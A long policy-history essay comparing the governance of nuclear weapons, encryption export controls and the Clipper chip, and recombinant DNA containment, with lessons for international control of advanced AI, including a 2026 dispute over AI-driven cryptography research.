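The NPT adopted a version of the arrangement that the 1946 planners had rejected. Its permitted group is the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons, and not to help any country outside the group make or acquire them. This ban complicated American help to Pakistan with warhead locks. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons or seek help building them, and to accept inspections of their nuclear material.

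In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, although both processes can produce material for a bomb. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

### How inspectors count material

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their work, known as *safeguards*, is largely bookkeeping. The operator of a plant reports how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, how much came in and went out, and how much remains. Inspectors check these figures with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits. They then calculate:

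material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency compares any shortfall with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount someone might be able to make one bomb from. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that weapons need) in uranium enriched to at least 20%.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone could not rule out the theft of several bombs' worth, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. The 1946 planners had worried about this problem.

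Safeguards are a system-level control that serves a technology-level goal. They can establish that the material at a particular plant has stayed where it should be. But the treaty aims to prevent new nuclear-armed states, which also requires that there be no secret plants. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme, and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency responded with an *Additional Protocol* that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. It applies only to the countries that have accepted it, about 140 according to Robichaud.

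Regulators can also neglect the wider goal. When the company GE Hitachi developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, the United States had to decide whether to license it. According to an essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that its role in nonproliferation was limited to overseeing that company, and the executive branch ignored the issue. As a result, the government never properly assessed whether laser enrichment would make secret plants harder to detect, a question the essay describes as having no obvious answer.

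### Could anyone design a bomb?

If designing a bomb required rare knowledge, secrecy might limit its spread even where inspection failed. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began to test this in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory hired physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in detail, and the laboratory's weapons experts told them what the result would be.

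The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which squeezes its core with precisely timed explosives, because a simpler design seemed too easy to prove much. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory thought would probably work. This was strong evidence that keeping basic designs secret would not hold back a country with a few good physicists. It was much weaker evidence that such a country could build a bomb, because the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, shape any metal, or lose months to failed experiments.

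In their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi emphasised tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. American designers told them that computer models of a nuclear explosion always simplify it, and that designers learn which simplifications matter only through years of work with experienced colleagues.

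The Soviet and British bomb programs give this argument some support. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one. If documents and memories could hold all the necessary knowledge, both countries should have been quicker. But both also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the delays were not due to a lack of tacit knowledge alone.

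MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". If every country stopped designing and testing them, the experts would eventually retire and their skill would be lost, so a later generation would have to work much of it out again. That generation would know that a bomb is possible, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that it would quickly arrive at a crude design. The argument is more convincing for compact, reliable modern warheads than for a country's first bomb.

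### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Since basic designs are hard to keep secret, nonproliferation depends heavily on keeping countries from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For two decades after the war, the cost of enrichment seemed to be a sufficient barrier. Krass recalls in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that people assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford a gaseous diffusion plant, then the only practical way to enrich uranium.

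The gas centrifuge removed much of that protection. It spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. In 1960, American officials estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years to build a centrifuge plant. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the officials also expected such a country to need help from a more advanced one and to have trouble keeping the plant secret.

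The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp thinks both obstacles have gone. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports, and that a secret programme would be extremely difficult to detect. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

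Uranium enrichment plants have become far smaller and cheaper, although the amount of uranium in a bomb has not fallen much. Toner's imaginary bomb, which needs less uranium every year, is therefore closer to reality than it first appears. According to MIT News, Kemp concluded that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he examined. He recommends paying more attention to why countries want a bomb.

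Other evidence suggests that centrifuges were harder to build than this implies. Iraq started its programme in 1987 with a decades-old, unclassified American design. The exportcontrols.info *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that by early 1988 Iraq was having many problems making parts and running test machines. Iraq turned to a foreign company, H+H, for help. Other governments bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who in 2004 admitted running a smuggling network. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that the network had supplied at least three countries: Iran, Libya and North Korea.

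A country that could develop a centrifuge by itself might still pay to save several years, so the existence of customers does not refute Kemp. But it suggests that foreign help was valuable and that controlling it could cause real delay. Robichaud thinks the controls worked surprisingly well, even against Khan. The results so far support him on this point. Libya gave up its programme, Iran has not built a bomb, and North Korea made its first one from plutonium.

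If Kemp is even partly right, dozens of countries could now enrich uranium for a weapon and have chosen not to, so denying them technology cannot be the main reason for their restraint. Most countries never started a weapons program, which fits this conclusion.

### Does civilian help spread weapons?

Helping countries with nuclear energy could undermine nonproliferation by giving them skills and materials for a bomb, or support it by giving the supplier influence and a reason to inspect. The United States began sharing civilian technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the NPT later made such sharing part of its bargain.

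In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that built nuclear power stations were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether each country had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons programme.

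| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The two comparisons give opposite results, and their percentages are based on only about fifteen new weapons programmes in total. One began in a country with a working power reactor, and four began in countries that were operating or building one. Iran was among the four, although work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began.

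Miller then controlled for differences in wealth and industry. Having a reactor in operation or under construction still raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, but this increase could easily be due to chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller also found that, among countries that pursued a bomb, those with nuclear energy programmes succeeded about as often as those without (four of nine, compared with three of eight). This result is also fragile, since counting North Korea as having an energy programme would change the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

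The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help and Miller counted only power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. Training and research may spread useful skills, while a power station also creates dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a government that broke the rules could lose its fuel. Weapons programmes may also have led some countries to build power reactors, since France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building theirs after starting such programmes.

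An energy programme also attracts attention from intelligence agencies, which can watch its reactors, scientists and purchases, and from inspectors, who visit its plants. Countries without one have sometimes escaped notice. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought a future bomb would depend on Iraq obtaining a large foreign reactor, but Iraq was moving towards secret enrichment. On this evidence, sharing civilian technology under inspection is less dangerous than Fuhrmann's results alone suggest. Its safety depends on a small number of suppliers insisting on the same conditions, and one that ignored them could undo much of the benefit.

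### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran was an NPT member under inspection when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants and ended most inspections. Since then, inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

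Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the IAEA's last count. This stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which matches the agency's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

They also do not know the location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency has never seen the plant and does not know whether it contains nuclear material.

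The use of force to stop Iran from getting the bomb has weakened control of its existing nuclear material. Iran probably has much less capacity to enrich uranium than before the war, but outsiders know much less about what remains. In a discouraging precedent, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

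The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November.

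Iran could also leave the NPT, which allows members to withdraw with three months' notice. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's leadership in September, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the head of parliament's national security committee said on 23 November that members would pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. The government has told the IAEA that it remains committed to resuming full inspections when conditions allow. The threat to leave may be partly a bargaining tool, but North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal, later tested a nuclear bomb.

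The dispute has weakened cooperation on the treaty as a whole. Its members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The five permitted nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The treaty's obligations remain in force after a failed conference. But the treaty requires most countries to give up the bomb for good, and they have less reason to accept stricter inspections if the five will not meet their own obligations.

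### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The comparison depends on whether AI has the features that made nuclear inspections possible.

AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on scarce inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that developers of advanced AI need large numbers of specialised chips, much as bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI when the paper was written. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find than a centrifuge plant in a building the size of a cafeteria, so the spread of AI may for now be easier to detect than the spread of nuclear weapons.

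The IAEA can use the same benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. No fixed amount of computing corresponds to a dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold as the computing needed to train one fell. Each additional bomb also requires more material, whereas a developer needs the largest cluster only to train a model, not to run copies of it.

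Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between civil and military use than AI does. Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast when they call this line sharp and say that AI has no equivalent, because enriching uranium for a power station takes most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. The reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. By the standard formula for isotope separation, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 4.5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%. Still, inspectors can measure the level of enrichment, and governments can agree on a limit.

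No comparable number separates an AI model for designing medicines from one for designing poisons, and the same model may do both. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this makes traditional arms control unsuitable. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to learn what its AI was for. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules would make military AI visibly different, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might help with military competition, but it would not address loss of control. Robichaud points out that AI safety experts worry just as much about a powerful civilian system with the wrong goals.

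Most countries could give up nuclear weapons and lose little, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep nuclear power. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose its civilian benefits too. Low demand, which probably did the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, therefore does little to limit the spread of AI.

Nuclear weapons programmes differ most from AI in how hard they are to copy. As Klyman and Piliero note, a state that gives another country a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and experts across borders, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. Anyone who has an AI model's weights can send them over the internet.

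Tacit knowledge also offers less protection against the spread of AI. A stolen bomb design does not include the skill of the people who made it work, but a copied model keeps the abilities it gained in training. Running it may take some engineering skill, but far less than creating it did. If MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies to AI, it applies mainly to the teams that train the most advanced models, whose practical experience is not in the weights. A long halt might cause some of that experience to fade, but models that had already been copied would keep their abilities.

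## Limits on encryption from the 1970s to 2026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private conversations, but it also hides the plans of criminals and foreign armies from the agencies that monitor them. An encryption program, like an AI model, is easy to copy and send abroad.

From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried two encryption policies that people often describe as one. The first, a form of technology-level nonproliferation, used export limits and pressure on researchers to try to stop strong encryption from spreading. The second, the Clipper chip of 1993, was closer to system-level control. It would have let strong encryption spread while giving the government access to each device through stored keys.

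### Pressure on researchers

Before the 1970s, most serious research on encryption took place inside secret agencies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had lost its near-monopoly on expertise.

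In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting encryption research to foreigners could break arms export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by the computer scientist George Davida, then withdrew it after he protested. The NSA sought a compromise, and the American Council on Education organised a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper but could not require it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

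Some researchers cooperated, but voluntary review did not cover anyone who declined or worked abroad, and the two most important ideas were already in print.

### Encryption as a munition

The government had more power over products. It classified encryption as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to export it. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the controls applied to products with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

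| Key length | Possible keys | Early public success at trying the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 1995: eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 1998: 56 hours, on a machine that cost less than $250,000 |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None |

The 40-bit limit let the NSA read foreign messages, but as computers became cheaper, criminals could read them too. The limit was fixed, like the AI capability limits that Toner criticises, and it harmed ordinary users more every year.

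Individuals could also get around the rules. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 customs officials began a criminal investigation into whether he had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them, without anyone exporting software.

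The distinction between a book and a program was hard to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated the amendment. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the Senate Commerce Committee also approved a bill to change the encryption export rules in 1999, though it went no further.

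The administration announced the relaxation in September 1999 and published the new rules on 14 January 2000. Some export controls remained. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report on their exports afterwards. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

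### What the export limits delayed

The limits did not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) collected information on 805 foreign products from 35 countries and found that development outside the United States was continuing and spreading to more countries. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to replicate that work in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States.

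The drop in the number of foreign products between the surveys does not mean encryption became harder to get, because both counts are lower bounds and very few products appear in both. Schneier and colleagues suggest that fewer products were needed once people could download software from anywhere. They also found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products.

Schneier and colleagues took the 1999 survey to show that the export limits did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of products cannot show this, because a product may exist without many people using it. Opponents of the limits said at the time that the limits were having an effect. In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption.

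The policy delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday software such as web browsers. Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, made one version with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Getting the strong version took extra steps, so many Americans used the weak one too. Someone with a secret to protect could find PGP or a foreign product, but most people used whatever came with their software. The limits probably gave the NSA several more years of easily readable traffic from ordinary users, while doing little to stop the determined adversaries who worried it most.

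### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different approach. Manufacturers would put the Clipper chip in telephones, where it would encrypt calls with a strong 80-bit key. The government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement called *key escrow*. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip received a serial number and its own permanent key when it was made. The government split a copy of the permanent key into two parts and gave them to two different agencies. Neither part revealed anything without the other.
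2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The caller's chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key. It added its serial number and a short checksum, encrypted all of this with a key common to all Clipper chips, and sent the result along with the call.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum, and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.
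5. Police with permission for a wiretap used the common key to read the serial number. They asked the two agencies for the parts of that chip's permanent key, put them together, recovered the temporary key and listened to the call.

The fourth step was supposed to stop people from using the strong encryption without giving the police access, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that it could not. The checksum had only 16 bits, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the test. A user could keep trying random strings on a chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype Blaze examined. The other person's chip would then accept the call as normal, but police who intercepted it would find only a meaningless serial number and key.

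Forty-two minutes is a long wait before a telephone call, though less of a problem for email. The designers could have made the checksum longer, but that would not have stopped people from encrypting a message with another program before it reached the chip. Police who decrypted the message with the escrowed key would then have found a second layer of encryption.

### Why escrow needed control of the alternatives

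Clipper was voluntary, and few private customers wanted it. They could buy foreign products or use PGP for free, and neither gave the American government a key. Requiring escrow would not have solved this problem unless other countries required it too.

Schneier and colleagues make this argument about later proposals for *back doors*, or deliberate ways for the authorities to get past encryption. Of the foreign encryption products they found, 44% were free and 34% had publicly available source code. Developers could also move, as the company Silent Circle did when it went from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it that year, other programmers continued it as separate projects in France, Germany and Tanzania.

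Schneier and colleagues concede that a back door would catch criminals too careless or lazy to switch to products without one, but they expect other mistakes would get those criminals caught. Police may reasonably value those cases more highly, since many criminals are careless. But most people who kept using the weakened products would be innocent, and a thief or hostile government that obtained the stored keys could read their messages too.

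Escrow could therefore control only the systems that contained it, and controlling the rest required something like nonproliferation. The government tried to do this with its export limits. From late 1996, it let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted plans to develop products with it, and it let them export products with key recovery at any strength after a single review. IBM's Lotus made a similar compromise in the international version of Notes, which used a 64-bit key but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only 40. By the time the government relaxed its rules in 2000, it had largely given up on using export limits to promote key recovery.

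### Weaknesses left in ordinary systems

To sell software abroad in the 1990s, companies had to build weak "export-grade" encryption options into it. When the rules changed, many left these options in place so that new programs could still communicate with old ones. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could make modern systems use the weak options.

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the kinds of encryption it accepts. In the FREAK attack, someone between the two changes this list to request export-grade RSA, and the website replies with a weak 512-bit key. (RSA keys must be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key.) A bug made many browsers accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took researchers several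 months in 1999, but by 2015 it took about seven hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept using the same weak key until their servers restarted, so an attacker who broke it once could read many connections.

Logjam attacked the Diffie-Hellman method. It exploited a flaw in the rules for secure connections, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Most of the affected websites used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each new connection in about a minute.

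More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's own, initially accepted the export-grade keys that FREAK exploited. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular secure sites. Companies soon issued fixes, and no major attack through either flaw is known. Still, a policy meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners left Americans exposed fifteen years after it ended. The limits damaged system-level security by requiring companies to deliberately weaken systems that the government wanted people to trust.

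### AI finds new weaknesses

In 2026 AI revived the conflict over encryption, but the government's aims had partly reversed. It now urged people to adopt stronger encryption and tried to keep others from learning how to break the encryption already in use.

AI companies made their first discoveries public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

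The company was much more secretive about weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the government but did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had not broken this encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

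The weaknesses do not affect the new standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to these standards. Eight large technology companies supported the call, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

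The NSA also reportedly tried to slow the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report of 3 December. It said that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Three days later, two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had paused too, and one of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that the NSA was considering three further rules:

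- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant discovery.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.

The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed to one. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was working with the companies to protect their research from foreign spies.

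### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about some discoveries but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers who find a threat to systems in use should tell the people responsible and give them time to respond. But she thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. People also trust an encryption method largely because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view of how encryption methods earn trust is common in the field.

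Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the next day that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic to a pause. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, he points out that nobody can steal an attack method that the companies have not discovered. He estimates that halting the work at the three leading laboratories would gain between a few months and a year or two. But the companies would know less about what was likely to break, and would find it harder to persuade others to prepare. Their models would also keep improving in general, so attacks might come very quickly once someone resumed the work.

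### Findings, models and repairs

The dispute concerns several measures that protect people in different ways.

| Measure | What it prevents | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a finding secret | Others using an attack that someone has already discovered | Someone else discovers it |
| Restricting the models that could find it again | Customers using those models to discover the attack | Another developer has a comparable model without the restriction |
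| Replacing the vulnerable encryption | The attack working, whoever discovers it | Some systems have not changed, or an attacker recorded messages before they did |

Keeping a finding secret can conflict with repairing the damage, because people need to know what to replace. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. The advice on repairs thus gave away part of the secret. Soghoian, a security researcher, worries that too little information will cause people to panic and replace their systems hastily, which could be costly and cause failures. Naming the vulnerable algorithms without explaining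 the attack would reduce that danger but would also show attackers where to look.

By 8 December Anthropic had banned its customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption, and had added safeguards to enforce the ban. These restrictions do not stop other developers, so they will achieve little once others have models that are equally good at mathematics. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind, while Mowshowitz thinks others would take about a year to repeat the discoveries. Even if he is right, the restrictions would stop being effective long before most of the world had replaced its encryption.

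These restrictions may also hinder the replacement of vulnerable encryption. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argues that engineers need the best models to understand the new attacks, find vulnerable systems and compare alternatives. Anthropic expects its safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, but admits that they may block legitimate work on new encryption and related mathematics. That percentage is a poor measure of the effect on cryptographers, because they make up a tiny share of the model's users. Grubbs thinks such restrictions could give the NSA the control over academic research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

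Of these measures, only replacing the encryption works even after everyone knows about the attack, but it cannot protect old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, in a passage that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Some messages will be exposed if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years that messages must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an adversary can break the current encryption.

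For example, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their encryption in the first half of 2027, so *y* is about half a year. If their messages must stay secret for five years and an adversary can read them in one year, messages sent just before the change will be exposed for four and a half years. Delaying the adversary by another year would reduce this to three and a half. Finishing the replacement in three months instead of six would halve the number of new messages at risk. Neither step fully protects messages that an adversary has already recorded, but with a delay, some of them will be out of date before anyone can read them.

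A pause in research is therefore more useful against an adversary who would steal the method than against one who would soon discover it independently. Its value also depends on which research stops. Once people have decided to abandon an old kind of encryption, a better attack on it adds little to the case for replacing it and gives spies something to steal. Attacks on the post-quantum standards are more useful to defenders, because they can reveal mistakes before the whole world depends on those standards. Pausing only attacks on the old encryption would seem to bring most of the benefit while losing less useful research, though Altman points out that methods for testing new algorithms can probably break older ones too, and Anthropic's ban covers attacks on both.

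The proposed security clearances could also exclude people whose help the defenders need. Schneier and colleagues note that researchers outside the United States designed AES and SHA-3, two of the American government's cryptographic standards. One of the Reuters sources said the government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' work, so that they could no longer read it themselves. The NSA's first look creates a different risk, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It could use a weakness against foreign governments until others learned of it, so it would have a reason to delay warning people who need to repair their systems.

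## Recombinant DNA, made-to-order genes and mirror life

In biotechnology, researchers proposed the first limits themselves, whereas the US government had tried to limit encryption against the wishes of many researchers. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they feared that bacteria able to live in people might acquire antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer viruses, then escape from the laboratory. Within two years, the goal had changed from stopping these experiments to containing them.

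### From a moratorium to containment rules

The scientists wanted the pause to last until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to keep the new organisms from spreading. Many researchers protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It was easier to observe than most halts would be because the technique was new, few laboratories could use it, and the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months.

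The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended that most of the work resume under containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned this approach into rules for the researchers it paid. The rules still banned a few kinds of experiment and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

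*Physical containment* keeps organisms inside a laboratory through equipment, building design and working habits. The NIH set four levels, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. *Biological containment* uses organisms that scientists have weakened so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could sometimes work in a less secure laboratory if they used a weaker organism. Both are system-level controls, because they govern the organisms in one laboratory and do not limit how many laboratories use the technique.

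The middle level of biological containment allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to preserve the new DNA under natural conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so spilling the whole litre could leave roughly 10,000 survivors. Scientists could accept that number because they combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers, and because most expected any survivors to be harmless or die out.

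Containment ended the halt by making the work acceptable, which is largely what Berg and his colleagues had asked for. The same thing happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT in 1976, then let it resume the next year under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The national moratorium might have ended soon anyway, since James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was already arguing at Asilomar for ending it. But the rules also reassured people outside science, and none of the bills introduced in Congress in 1977 to regulate the research became law. The technology then spread quickly. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, opened in 1976, and insulin made by recombinant bacteria went on sale in 1982.

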